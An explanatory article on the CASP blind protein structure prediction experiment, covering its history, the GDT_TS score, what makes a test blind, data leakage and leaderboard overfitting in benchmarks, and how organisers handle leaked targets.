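# The CASP blind prediction experiment as a model of prospective evaluation

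## Protein structures, and how CASP began

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is an experiment that tests how well computer methods predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has run every two years since 1994. The organisers publish the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have just determined, or are about to determine, but have not yet released. Research groups around the world submit predicted structures before a deadline, and outside scientists compare them with the experimental results. The seventeenth round, CASP17, closed with a conference in Rome around the start of December 2026.

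Outside biology, CASP is best known for its fourteenth round, in 2020, when DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold2 predicted the structures of many single proteins about as accurately as experiments determine them. The design of the test also matters for evaluating AI systems more generally, because if the answers to a test are already published, they may have been in the system's training data.

### Sequence, structure and the Protein Data Bank

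Proteins perform most of the tasks in living things. Haemoglobin carries oxygen, myosin moves muscles, and pepsin digests food. Each protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty common kinds, and their order along the chain is the protein's sequence. Biologists write the sequence as a string of letters and can read it from the gene. Inside the cell, the chain folds into a particular shape, and the positions of its atoms are the protein's structure. According to NIGMS's *More Than 25 Years of Competition and Collaboration Advance the Prediction* (2021), an article from the US medical research institute that helps fund CASP, a protein's structure allows it to do its own job, and misfolded proteins can cause diseases such as Parkinson's.

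A protein's structure is much harder to determine than its sequence. In X-ray crystallography, the oldest method, a laboratory grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and works out the positions of the atoms from the resulting pattern. A single structure can take years. "Either you have the answer, or you have nothing," John Moult, the University of Maryland computational biologist who co-founded CASP, told Chen in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) report in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that they had X-ray data on a receptor from a microbe's cell membrane for almost a decade without managing to turn them into a structure.

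Since a protein's sequence determines its structure, a computer should in principle be able to predict the structure from the sequence. One difficulty is the number of possible shapes. *A Deep Dive into Modeling and Mechanisms* (Hsu, Jang and Krishnapura, 2021) reports Moult's example of a chain of 361 amino acids. If each could take only three positions, the chain would have 3^361 possible arrangements, a number with 173 digits, and Moult considered even that an underestimate. Another difficulty is that the energy separating the folded chain from an unfolded one is small compared with the individual forces between its atoms, so a slight error in the physics can favour the wrong shape.

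The structures that laboratories do determine go into the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive. It opened in 1971 with seven structures, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*, a paper on the archive's support service. RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* list 2,871 entries at the end of 1994, the year of the first CASP, and 245,392 at the end of 2025. On 1 April 2026 RCSB PDB (2026) counted 251,806, the great majority proteins and the rest mostly DNA, RNA or proteins bound to other molecules. About four in five came from crystallography. Most of the others came from electron microscopy, which images molecules directly, or nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which is used to infer distances between atoms from their magnetic behaviour.

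People who predict protein structures draw most of their material from the PDB, since a protein often resembles a related one whose structure is already known. But PDB entries make poor test questions, because any entrant can look them up and any program may have learned from them.

### Postdiction

In the early 1990s the field seemed to be moving fast. Researchers had new, simplified physical descriptions of the protein chain, and a new technique called threading, in which a program tries a sequence against each known fold and picks the best fit. Reports of success followed, but Lupas and colleagues write that the methods did much less well when biologists applied them to real problems, and that it became apparent that some of the successes might have been "postdiction", in which the predictors already knew the structures they were predicting.

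This could happen without anyone cheating. A person who models a protein makes dozens of choices about which known structure to start from, how to line up the two sequences and how much weight to give each term in an energy formula. Modelers who already know the right answer will naturally tend to keep the choices that bring the result closer to it and drop the others, and the published paper then presents the method as one that works. A referee sees the final match but cannot count the attempts behind it. Moult told Hsu and colleagues that modelers had too much leeway because work on a virtual protein lacks the discipline that a laboratory experiment imposes, and that CASP was a simple way of "putting the rigor back into the process". He had been harsher in a 1999 lecture in Washington. According to PSW Science's *The 2,101st Meeting of the Society* (1999), he said that thirty years of small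 groups working largely in isolation and publishing in peer-reviewed journals had brought gradual progress, "with many false leads receiving acceptance".

### The first round

Moult and three colleagues organised the first round, CASP1, in 1994. In *A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods*, Moult, Pedersen and colleagues (1995) wrote that the only objective way to judge prediction methods is to make sure that the predictors do not know the answers. The organisers therefore asked crystallographers and NMR laboratories for proteins whose structures were nearly finished, or finished but not yet discussed in public. They obtained information on 33 proteins, but some laboratories did not finish in time and others made their structures public without giving predictors enough notice. In the end, 24 targets received at least one prediction.

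Thirty-five teams took part between March and the end of October. The organisers sorted the predictions into three types, each with its own assessment team. Michael James of the University of Alberta led the assessment of comparative modelling, where the target has a clear relative of known structure. Shoshana Wodak of the Free University of Brussels led the assessment of threading, and Fred Cohen of the University of California at San Francisco led that of ab initio prediction, which starts from the sequence without directly using known structures. The assessors had one month to finish before the meeting, held from 4 to 8 December at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast.

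The entrants' abstracts in the programme of CASP's *Meeting on Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (1994) show what it was like to make predictions without knowing the answer. Neil Clarke of Johns Hopkins University ran a threading program about five years old on a protein called BphC, and it matched the protein to the fold of the enzyme catalase. Clarke suspected from circumstantial evidence that the protein looked more like a different enzyme, glycolate oxidase, and admitted to having "tried very hard" to get the program to favour that match, but it kept ranking catalase higher. He had only a hunch to guide his adjustments, whereas someone who knew the structure could have kept adjusting the program until it gave the right match.

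The results were poor. Lupas and colleagues reported that only copying the structure of a related protein worked reliably, and even then entrants found it hard to produce anything closer to the target than the relative itself. Attempts to improve a predicted structure by minimising its calculated energy seemed only to make it worse. Predictions for targets without a detectable relative were essentially random. Moult and colleagues wrote that "Plenty went wrong", and they thought this was the main value of the exercise.

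The organisers were cautious about what the round could prove. Four of the people they regarded as key to ab initio prediction had not taken part, two of them after agreeing to. Entrants could not tell how seriously their colleagues would take the outcome, so some had probably put in more effort than others. A few teams had submitted only one prediction, which is too little to judge a method by. For these reasons, the organisers asked readers not to use the results to condemn or exalt any group. But they were firm that, from then on, anyone who claimed predictive ability for an algorithm should have to demonstrate it in this way.

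The community accepted the idea quickly. The second round, in 1996, had 42 targets, about 70 groups and more than 900 predictions. Accuracy improved more slowly, and the *New York Times* headed its report on that round "Proteins 1, Computer 0".

### One round, step by step

The procedure has grown since 1994, but CASP17 still follows its outline. A round begins with a call for targets. CASP (2026) asked experimental laboratories for details of structures that they expected to make public before September 2026, and accepted suggestions until 10 July. A laboratory could fill in a web form, send an email, or tick a box marked "CASP target" while depositing its structure in the PDB. The experiment depends on laboratories' willingness to share this information, and on the time between a laboratory learning that a structure is coming and the structure becoming public.

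Registration opened on 31 March, and the organisers began testing their connections to the automatic servers on 13 April. CASP has two kinds of entrant. Server groups are programs that receive a sequence and return a predicted structure with no human help, while human groups may use any program and intervene by hand. By the middle of the season, 269 groups had registered, 74 of them servers.

The organisers released the first sequences in the week of 27 April and planned to release 50 to 100 targets in all, the last by 31 July. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, they post new targets at about 9:30 a.m. Pacific time on working days and send them automatically to the prediction servers. They release at most three targets a day for servers and usually one or two for human groups. Servers usually have 72 hours to respond and human groups two weeks, with submissions closing at 9 a.m.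 on the day the target expires. Both may submit up to five predicted structures per target, and must estimate how reliable each prediction is at every amino acid.

In CASP17, the organisers released protein targets twice. They left the stoichiometry (the number of copies of each chain in the complete molecule) out of the first release so that entrants had to predict it too. The second release included it where the organisers knew it, and began a new stage of prediction.

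Meanwhile, the laboratories finish their work. Each set of experimental coordinates becomes the reference structure when it arrives, and the organisers compute how closely every submission matches it. Independent assessors, one person or team for each category, interpret the numbers and may add measures of their own. This work was scheduled for August to October. Entrants also had to submit an abstract describing their methods, or they would receive neither recognition from the assessors nor a talk at the conference. The season ran slightly past its planned end of 31 August, and the site announced the close on 11 September.

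In November the organisers invite the groups with the most accurate predictions and the most interesting methods to speak at the conference. All predictions and numerical results go online shortly before it. Press reports can appear before the full analysis. On 30 November Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had taken several first places, including the top combined score for single proteins. Their source was the supercomputer centre, one of the two institutions in the team. The team's software runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their outputs. The full record of a round is published later in a special issue of a journal, in recent rounds *Proteins*. The organisers' overview of the 2024 round, *Progress and Bottlenecks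 for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, 2025), appeared there in November 2025.

### GDT_TS, the basic score

To compare tens of thousands of predicted structures the organisers need a number, and since the third round the most familiar one has been GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. It looks only at the C-alpha atoms, the central carbon atom in each amino acid, which together trace the path of the chain. A program lays the predicted structure over the reference structure and measures how far each C-alpha atom lies from its proper place. The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre; neighbouring C-alpha atoms in a chain sit about 3.8 Å apart. The score is

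GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

where P1 is the percentage of the reference structure's C-alpha atoms that the prediction places within 1 Å, P2 the percentage within 2 Å, and so on for 4 and 8 Å. There are many ways to lay one structure over another, so the software searches for the best. *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes* sets out the usual procedure: fit the structures together on a small set of atoms, find all the atoms that now fall within the cutoff, refit on those, and repeat until the set stops changing. The program tries many starting sets, separately for each cutoff, and keeps the largest result.

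Take an invented protein of 120 amino acids.

| Distance from the correct position | C-alpha atoms | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| within 1 Å | 60 | 50 |
| within 2 Å | 84 | 70 |
| within 4 Å | 102 | 85 |
| within 8 Å | 114 | 95 |

The four percentages add up to 300, so their average is 75. The counts are cumulative, so an atom within 1 Å gets full credit, one between 1 and 2 Å gets three quarters, one between 2 and 4 Å gets half, and one between 4 and 8 Å gets a quarter.

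The six atoms beyond 8 Å add nothing to the score, however far out they are. Suppose they form a loose tail at the end of the chain. If the tail swings from 10 Å to 20 Å out, GDT_TS stays at 75. An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), squares every distance before averaging. If the other 114 atoms have an RMSD of 2.5 Å, the same swing raises the RMSD for all 120 atoms from 3.3 to 5.1 Å. GDT_TS can therefore give credit to a prediction that is right in places and wrong in others, while RMSD might make it look wrong throughout.

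Lupas and colleagues, who assessed part of CASP14, offer a rough guide to the scale. A score around 20 means a largely random structure. Around 50 the chain follows the right overall path, and around 70 it is right both overall and locally. Above 80 more of the details are correct, and above 95 a prediction is as accurate as a structure built from experimental data. The top threshold is not exact, since they also count 92.4, AlphaFold2's median at CASP14, as within the experimental range. A prediction would score 90, just below that median, if, for example, every C-alpha atom lay within 2 Å of its correct position and 60 per cent lay within 1 Å.

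A program could earn the same 90 on a protein whose structure has been in the PDB for years, and the score alone would not show that the structure was already known. An evaluation is prospective if the answers become available only after the predictions are fixed, and retrospective if they were already available when someone built or ran the method.

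## What makes a prediction blind

CASP's organisers call their experiment blind, which asks for more than a prospective test does. A prediction is blind if it meets three conditions:

- The entrant submitted it by a recorded date and cannot revise it.
- On that date the answer was out of the entrant's reach.
- Nobody can change the question or the scoring once the answer is out.

If a prediction has no recorded date, it may have been made after the answer was known. An entrant with access to the answer may copy it or unintentionally bias the prediction towards it, as some modelers probably did in the early 1990s. Organisers who can drop targets or switch measures after seeing the results can make almost any entrant look good.

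CASP applies the rule about scoring less strictly than the other two, since its assessors may add their own measures after groups submit their predictions. In the 2024 round, CASP16, the assessors for nucleic acids (RNA and DNA) ranked groups on three measures of accuracy, weighted 30, 30 and 40 per cent. Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* that the leading groups stayed in front under other reasonable scoring choices. CASP also asks assessors to apply the previous round's criteria where possible, so that readers can see the effect of a change in scoring. The choice of measure could still decide a close ranking, but it has much less effect on whether a prediction is judged to resemble the experimental structure.

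### Tests that resemble blind prediction

Several common kinds of test offer some of the same protection.

| Test | How it works | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | A developer sets aside part of the existing data, trains on the rest, and tests on the part set aside. | The developer usually has the answers, and can change the method and run the test again. |
| Private test set, used repeatedly | An organiser keeps the answers secret and scores submissions on request. | Entrants can revise their predictions after every score. |
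| Split by date | A developer trains on data from before a cutoff date and tests on data from after it. | The answers are already public when the developer runs the test. |
| Preregistration | Researchers publish a hypothesis and a plan of analysis before they look at the data. | Nobody else keeps the data from them, and the plan need not predict each result. |

A split by date keeps the test answers out of the training data but does not make the test blind, because developers can still look at the test scores while choosing a version of the program, its settings and when to stop improving it. DeepMind used a date split to test AlphaFold2 on recent PDB structures, whereas its CASP14 predictions were blind. Preregistration does less than CASP to keep the answer from researchers, but it is stricter about scoring because researchers name the measure in advance.

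### Hard cases

A CASP prediction is blind as long as the entrant cannot get hold of the target's structure, even if a laboratory solved it months before CASP released the sequence. *Some of the most interesting CASP11 targets* (Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues, 2015) describes blind prediction as prediction on proteins "with hitherto unknown structures", but CASP's current wording, structures that are "not yet public", fits the practice better. The same target can therefore be blind for one group and not for another. In CASP16, group 338 told the organisers that it had experimental data on one target, an RNA called raiA. Because of this disclosure, Kretsch and colleagues were able to leave that group's predictions for the target out of the ranking and keep everyone else's.

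Nobody can leak a structure that has not been solved, but organisers cannot score predictions of it until a laboratory solves it. CASP1 lost some of its targets because laboratories had not solved them. Where measurements are cheap, organisers can have them made for the contest. *Ribonanza*, an RNA project, ran a three-month contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. Contestants predicted how the parts of an RNA molecule react with certain chemicals, which gives clues to its shape. The organisers reserved a million sequences for the final evaluation, and they made and measured the vast majority of these molecules after the contest had begun. They also made these molecules longer than those in the training data, so that contestants could not succeed by learning only the shorter kind.

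Entrants in a blind test may use any public information, which can help or mislead them. OLE, an RNA of 577 nucleotides, had no usable template in CASP16, but it had many known relatives in other organisms and published research on its function. Some groups predicted its overall fold correctly. For another target, a short piece of DNA that binds dopamine, earlier papers had proposed which bases pair up. The experimental structure did not match that proposal, and no team predicted the fold correctly.

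Sometimes the structure of a molecule related to the target becomes public while predictions are still open. This happened in RNA-Puzzles, a long-running series of blind tests of RNA structure prediction, with a very large RNA from the GOLLD family. During the prediction period, two publications and several PDB entries described related structures. According to *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2025), the expert team Vfold still missed the fold, with a TM-align score of 0.373. TM-align measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the overall shapes of two structures agree, and about 0.45 marks a correct fold. Automatic programs in a Kaggle contest that Lee and colleagues ran in 2025 found a related structure and scored above 0.8.

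Predictions like these are still blind, since the target's own structure was not available. But the target has become easier, though only for those who predict after the relative appears. Assessors therefore need to judge difficulty by what was public at the deadline. For each RNA target, Kretsch and colleagues searched all the RNA structures that the PDB had released before the target's deadline and picked the one most like the reference structure. For one CASP16 target, the best match scored 0.999. Predictions for it were blind, yet an almost identical structure was already in the PDB. The assessors kept such easy targets on purpose, partly to check that their measures worked, but these targets showed little about how well a program handles anything new.

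### A secret test queried a thousand times

An entrant can learn about hidden answers from scores without seeing the answers. Suppose someone makes a thousand versions of a program, all equally good, with a true average score of 0.45. The organisers test each version on 20 hidden targets, and the score on each target varies randomly around the true average with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average over 20 targets then has a standard deviation of about 0.022. The best of the thousand averages will typically be a little more than three standard deviations above the true value, at about 0.52. The entrant picks that version and appears to have made progress. Real versions resemble each other, which makes the effect smaller, but an entrant who studies the scores and adjusts the program can gain more than chance alone would give. Public leaderboards for AI models have the same problem.

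The contest that Lee and colleagues ran shows the danger of repeatedly scoring programs on the same hidden targets, and a remedy. For three months, more than 1,700 teams could submit programs to Kaggle's servers, which ran them on hidden RNA targets and displayed each team's average score. The top three teams finished with averages of 0.671, 0.653 and 0.615, while Vfold, the expert baseline team, had 0.461. The organisers then closed the contest and ran the programs on 20 targets whose sequences and structures became public only afterwards. Ten of these were RNA-Puzzles targets that Vfold had also attempted. On those ten, the same three teams averaged 0.491, 0.418 and 0.425, and Vfold averaged 0.507.

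The teams' large lead disappeared, but the repeated scoring was probably only part of the reason. During the contest, the teams had worked on many of the targets nearly a year after Vfold did, and could use related structures and other people's CASP16 predictions published in the meantime. The final test also used different targets. The leaderboard still had some value despite the feedback, since the three teams that led it also ranked highest among the contestants in the final test.

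### Near-copies behind a date split

Structures released after a cutoff date are new to the PDB, but many differ little from older ones, because laboratories often solve the same protein's structure many times with slightly different ligands (small molecules, such as drugs, that bind to it). In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the test scores of programs that predict the structure of a protein and its ligand together. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, first became available in 2025.

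One benchmark tested four programs, AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, on structures that the PDB released between 30 September 2021 and 9 January 2025. All four had been trained only on structures from before that period. The researchers kept only good-quality crystal structures with relevant ligands and removed near-duplicates within the set, which left 2,600 complexes. Each program made 25 predictions per complex, and the researchers scored the one that it ranked highest. They counted it as a success if the ligand lay within 2 Å of its correct position and the distances between ligand and protein were largely right.

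The researchers then looked for near-copies by finding the training complex most like each test complex and scoring the pair's similarity from 0 to 100. The score was high only if a ligand of similar shape and chemistry sat in a similar way in a similar pocket. All four programs did better the more closely a test complex resembled something in their training data. About 75 per cent of the ligands scored above 50, even though every complex was newer than the cutoff. In PoseBusters, an older and widely used benchmark, the figure was 87 per cent.

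The programs predicted the shape of the binding pocket well for 90 to 92 per cent of the complexes, so most failures came from the ligand's position. On familiar complexes, copying the ligand's position from the closest training complex and adjusting it to fit came close to AlphaFold 3, at least when judged on the ligand's position alone. But this required knowing which training complex was closest, which nobody would know in advance. Boltz-2, a later program trained on over 25,000 additional PDB entries, did not seem to do better on the unfamiliar complexes, although its training data included close relatives of more of the test complexes.

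The unfamiliar complexes might be harder, so Škrinjar and colleagues checked this with redocking. They gave a conventional docking program the correct shape of the protein and used it only to fit the ligand back in. The program did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, which suggests that the unfamiliar ones are not physically harder. But redocking is easier than predicting both molecules at once, so the check cannot rule out every difference in difficulty.

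An overall average can hide poor results on unfamiliar cases. *Pearl* (2025), a paper on a newer program of the same type, reports success rates on Runs N' Poses of 85.2 per cent for its own program and 74.4 per cent for AlphaFold 3, when the best of several predictions counts and must be physically plausible. In an invented example, a program that succeeded on 90 per cent of the familiar three quarters of a benchmark and on only 30 per cent of the rest would average 75 per cent. Benchmarks therefore need to give results by similarity to the training data as well as an average. In the slides *RNA Puzzles*, Miao (2026), one of that series' organisers, calls data leakage a real risk of the AI era and suggests separate categories for cases that a program could have learned from data and cases it has never seen.

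### The same test with cleaner training data

Other programs predict how strongly a ligand binds, which matters because a drug usually has to bind tightly to work. Developers commonly train them on PDBbind, a collection of about 19,400 complexes with measured binding strengths, and test them on the CASF set. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) reported that PDBbind's training and test portions contained similar proteins and ligands. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) then examined how much this overlap mattered.

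Graber and colleagues compared every CASF complex with every training complex on protein shape, ligand chemistry, the ligand's position and binding strength. Nearly 600 pairs matched closely, involving 49 per cent of the CASF complexes. They removed the training complexes in those pairs, about 4 per cent of the training set, and then another 7.8 per cent that largely duplicated one another. They called the remaining set CleanSplit and retrained two published programs on it, without changing the test.

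The table gives the errors on the 285 complexes in CASF-2016. An error of 1 means the predicted binding strength is off by a factor of ten.

| Method | Error after training on PDBbind | Error after training on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Pafnucy, a published program | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS, the program by Graber and colleagues | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| Average of the five most similar training complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
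| Average of the five training complexes with the most similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |
| GEMS with all information about the protein removed | 1.424 | 1.572 |

Pafnucy's typical error grew from a factor of about 11 to about 30, leaving it only slightly ahead of a method that looks up similar complexes and averages their values. GenScore, the other retrained program, lost much less and ended at 1.362. On the original data, GEMS could also beat the look-up methods without any information about the protein, so it must have been relying on what it had learned about ligands.

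The retrained programs might have done worse simply because they had less training data. Graber and colleagues could test this on GEMS, because 144 of the 285 test complexes had no close match in PDBbind to begin with. On these, GEMS had a lower error after training on the smaller, cleaned data (1.367) than after training on the full data (1.483), which is evidence that the near-copies had encouraged memorisation. GEMS's own good score is harder to interpret. Its first version did much worse on the test after training on CleanSplit, and the researchers reached the final result only after substantial changes to the design. The test answers were public the whole time, so even the score on the cleaned data is retrospective.

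Retrospective tests can also make a method look worse than it is. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) describes a case in which researchers fitted known ligands less accurately into structures predicted by AlphaFold2 than into experimental ones. But when they searched for new ligands, both kinds of structure led them to similar numbers, of similar quality. The predicted structures may have shown other shapes that the protein really takes, which suit other ligands. An earlier version of the study, *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, reports that AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 put 92 to 94 per cent of the ligands in the right part of Mac1, a coronavirus enzyme. A conventional docking program did so for 83 per cent, even though it started from an experimental structure of the enzyme.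 Many of these ligands were unlike those in the training data, but all of them bind to one protein, so the result does not establish how the programs would do on unfamiliar proteins.

### Nucleic acids in CASP16

By 2024 deep learning had transformed protein structure prediction, and AlphaFold 3 had extended the approach to RNA and DNA. CASP's website mentions unattributed claims that deep learning had solved nucleic acid structures too. CASP16 tested these claims with 42 targets and 65 groups. Predictions were generally poor, and none for a natural RNA of a previously unseen kind scored above 0.8.

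Kretsch and colleagues chose a score of 0.8 as a reasonable goal after comparing structures of the same RNA that different laboratories had solved independently. When the experiments were detailed enough, these structures agreed with scores between 0.8 and 1.0. Groups predicted an acceptable fold for 21 of 36 single-molecule targets, and a similar structure already existed as a template for all but two of those 21.

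To compare CASP16 with two earlier blind tests, RNA-Puzzles and CASP15, the assessors subtracted the best template's score from the best prediction's score for each target. The difference is the gain over what was already in the PDB.

| Predictions | Before CASP16 (31 targets) | CASP16 (34 targets) | p-value for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entrants | 0.027 ± 0.014 | 0.060 ± 0.016 | 0.13 |
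| Automatic servers only | −0.067 ± 0.012 | 0.022 ± 0.017 | 0.00008 |

The best CASP16 predictions beat the best templates by 0.060 on average, a small gain on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was larger than in the earlier tests, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). A change at least this large would occur about 13 per cent of the time if there had been no real improvement. With around 30 targets in each group, the comparison could easily miss a modest improvement.

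The servers clearly improved. Their predictions used to be worse than the best template and are now about level with it. But the three best groups were all human groups, and 12 groups beat the AlphaFold 3 server on single molecules. Deep learning still contributed to the human groups' results, since many of them used AlphaFold 3 to generate candidate structures and then chose among them.

The assessors' method could both understate and overstate the gain. They found the best template by comparing old structures with the reference structure, which no entrant could have done, so even a skilled entrant might fail to beat that template. But they also picked the best prediction with hindsight from up to five submissions per group, so a round with more groups had more chances of a good one. They left out four artificial RNAs from CASP15 because human experts had guessed the designers' intentions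 from the sequences and done unusually well. Including them would have improved the CASP15 results and made the improvement in CASP16 smaller.

Lee and colleagues launched their Kaggle contest partly because of this modest progress. The winning program searched the PDB for templates and, for some targets, used a deep learning method instead. On the final 20 targets, it would have done better with template search alone. The top three programs beat AlphaFold 3 by a significant margin. Virginia Tech's *Computer scientists develop a new AI tool that rivals AlphaFold 3* (2026) describes a new method, RNAbpFlow, as strong where there is little data on related sequences, though established servers still do better on larger RNAs. RNAbpFlow's developers planned to enter an improved version in CASP17, which released 35 RNA targets in 2026.

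### Differences in difficulty

A method may score lower in a blind test than on an ordinary benchmark partly because blind targets tend to be harder, so the difference does not measure leakage alone. Laboratories and organisers often choose these targets because they are unusual, and the CASP17 organisers asked specifically, in several categories, for structures without known relatives.

The final test in the Kaggle contest shows how large this effect can be. Half of its 20 targets came from RNA-Puzzles, and the other half were structures that independent laboratories released in the PDB after the contest closed. The contestants' programs could not have learned from the answers to either half. Yet the winning program averaged 0.491 on the RNA-Puzzles targets and 0.577 on all 20, which implies about 0.66 on the other 10. Leakage of the answers cannot explain this gap of about 0.17. The CleanSplit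 study avoids this problem by testing on the same complexes before and after cleaning the training data, and Runs N' Poses reduces it with the redocking check. Comparing CASP16 with earlier blind tests requires assuming that the best available template is a fair measure of how hard an RNA is to predict.

The contest's 20 targets could no longer serve as a blind test once their structures were public. Lee and colleagues then found that dropping the deep learning part of the winning program would have raised its average score from 0.577 to 0.593. They also combined ideas from several teams into a new program, RNAPro, which scored 0.640 on the same targets. RNAPro may well be better than the programs it draws on, but its developers could see how those programs had done on the 20 targets before they built it. Lee and colleagues write that only a new blind test can confirm the improvement.

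## How answers can leak and what CASP does about it

CASP's organisers publish a target's sequence while an outside laboratory holds the structure, which is often also awaiting release in the PDB. Before the prediction deadline, the PDB may release the structure, or a rival laboratory may publish the same protein's structure. The organisers' description of the target may also reveal part of the answer, entrants may see one another's predictions, and someone in the laboratory may tell a friend. CASP's rules deal well with early release but can do little about private conversations.

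### Embargoes and deadlines

In the early rounds, the organisers wrote to individual laboratories around the world, most of which could offer only one protein. By CASP7, in 2006, nearly all targets came from structural genomics centres, which determine protein structures in bulk. According to Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, the largest centres agreed that the PDB would hold each finished structure for three weeks before releasing it, so these structures were complete before CASP published the sequences. Kryshtafovych, Prlic and colleagues (2007), in *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities at the protein structure prediction*, describe a four-week hold, into which the organisers fitted prediction windows of about three weeks.

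CASP's *Target Submission Instructions* for the 2026 round give a longer hold of eight weeks before release for structures that laboratories mark as CASP targets in the PDB. CASP asks for structures that laboratories can hold back for at least four weeks after submitting them. Until predictions close, laboratories must not post preprints, publish abstracts or put pictures of the structure on their websites.

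Shorter deadlines leave less time for a leak. In CASP7 the organisers cut the time for human groups to about three weeks, and servers had 48 hours. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that the tighter schedule helped reduce cancellations after leaks from 11 in CASP6 to four. Moult and colleagues call leaks "a particular problem in CASP6" and list the small number in CASP7 among the advantages of the PDB hold. Both changes affected the same round, so it is unclear from these figures which mattered more.

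Four leaks among 104 targets, each open for about three weeks, is roughly one leak for every 550 days that a target is open. If leaks were equally likely on every day, a round of 100 targets would have about four leaks with a three-week window and two or three with a two-week window. With a three-day window, like the one servers have now, there would be about one leak every two rounds. Leaks probably become more likely as publication approaches, in which case short windows help even more.

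Some methods need weeks of computing, so CASP7 extended the deadline for some targets, mainly the hardest, in some cases to six weeks. The organisers encouraged groups to submit by a "soft" deadline at three weeks and to resubmit before the final deadline if they could improve their predictions. If the structure leaked between the two dates, the organisers could use the earlier predictions.

The organisers had to close a target early once, when the PDB released the structure of T0295 a day before the final deadline. They closed the target immediately and e-mailed entrants to say that predictions accepted after 12 June would not count, even if the group had received a confirmation. The e-mail appears in *Latest news from CASP7*.

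To apply such a rule, the organisers must know when each prediction arrived. CASP gives every accepted submission an accession number, which records which group made a prediction for which target. Submissions go to CASP's own computers, so an entrant cannot backdate one. By CASP9, the rule for late leaks was at the top of CASP's *Target List*. If information got out more than three weeks after a target's release, only predictions from the first three weeks would count.

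### When a structure gets out early

If a leak comes sooner, the organisers usually cancel the target. In CASP7 they used software to watch for newly released structures, and they also hear of leaks from laboratories and entrants. During CASP ROLL, a version of the experiment that ran between the regular rounds, the PDB released the structure of target R0004 a week early, and the organisers cancelled the target. beta_helix, a staff member of the online protein-folding game Foldit, told players about it in *Fourth CASP ROLL target R0004 has been cancelled*.

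An embargo binds only the laboratory that supplies the target, and other laboratories may be working on the same protein. In June 2006 the organisers cancelled target T0294 because another group had published its structure less than three weeks after CASP released the sequence. The organisers said that the centre that provided the target was not at fault, in a notice that a participant copied into *CASP7 confusion* (2006), a forum thread Philippart started.

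On 24 June 2022, during CASP15, the organisers released a protein complex, H1164, as a target. About half an hour later, the laboratory that had supplied it wrote that a preprint of a competing structure had just appeared. The organisers cancelled H1164 within about an hour of releasing it (Protein Structure Prediction Center, 2024, public message board).

In CASP14, the organisers learned that the PDB was due to release the structure of another complex, H1046, three days before the prediction deadline, so they brought the deadline forward to 23 June 2020. They then discovered that a paper describing the complex had been online since 17 June. Because most predictions of the whole complex had arrived after that date, they cancelled it as a target. About two thirds of the predictions they had received for its separate chains were older than the paper. The organisers kept the chains for the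 time being and asked the assessors to check the submission dates before deciding whether to use them.

The table gives the published counts for four rounds. The CASP7 counts come from Moult and colleagues and from Kryshtafovych and colleagues. The counts for later rounds come from *Target highlights in CASP13* (Lepore, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, 2019), *Target highlights in CASP14* (2021) and *Protein target highlights in CASP15* (2023).

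| Round | Targets released | Cancelled | Published reasons | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP7 (2006) | 104 | 9 | early release (4), poor structure (3), no structure (2) | 95 |
| CASP13 (2018) | 75 | 8 | no structure in time, or early release | 67 |
| CASP14 (2020) | 65 | 8 | no structure in time | 57 |
| CASP15 (2022) | 98 | 5 | no structure in time | 93 |

The counts for CASP14 and CASP15 include no leaks, although H1046 and H1164 were both dropped because of publications. The CASP14 paper may have counted H1046 as kept because its chains stayed in the round, and the CASP15 paper may have left out H1164 because its release lasted only an hour. Even with these two added, CASP lost more targets in those rounds to unfinished structures than to known leaks. These figures would not include a structure that was shared privately.

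### Partial leaks and related structures

Sometimes only part of an answer leaks, and the organisers have to decide whether the rest is still worth predicting. CASP14 included an RNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, with more than 2,000 amino acids. A preprint about its structure was already online, but the organisers and the assessors for the hardest targets concluded that its ribbon diagrams, which are simplified drawings of a protein's fold, showed only about 550 amino acids. They used selected parts of the protein as targets and gave all entrants a link to the preprint.

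Later that season, the organisers heard that a doctoral thesis describing parts of another target, the complex H1097, was online. They posted a link to it "to level playing field" and contacted the laboratory. Most of the pictures in the thesis turned out to show structures that other people had solved, and the laboratory had collected the data for the most interesting parts of the complex only that spring.

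Telling everyone removes the advantage of the few entrants who had already found the document, but the target is still easier than it was before. Even without exact atomic positions, a drawing can help an entrant choose between two possible folds, so a good score on such a target is weaker evidence for a method.

A related structure that appears during the season also makes a target easier for those who submit later, as happened with the GOLLD RNA. This affects servers least, because they all have to answer within three days and so work with almost the same PDB. For CASP17, the organisers planned shorter windows for RNA and DNA targets, because laboratories can obtain some of these structures quickly.

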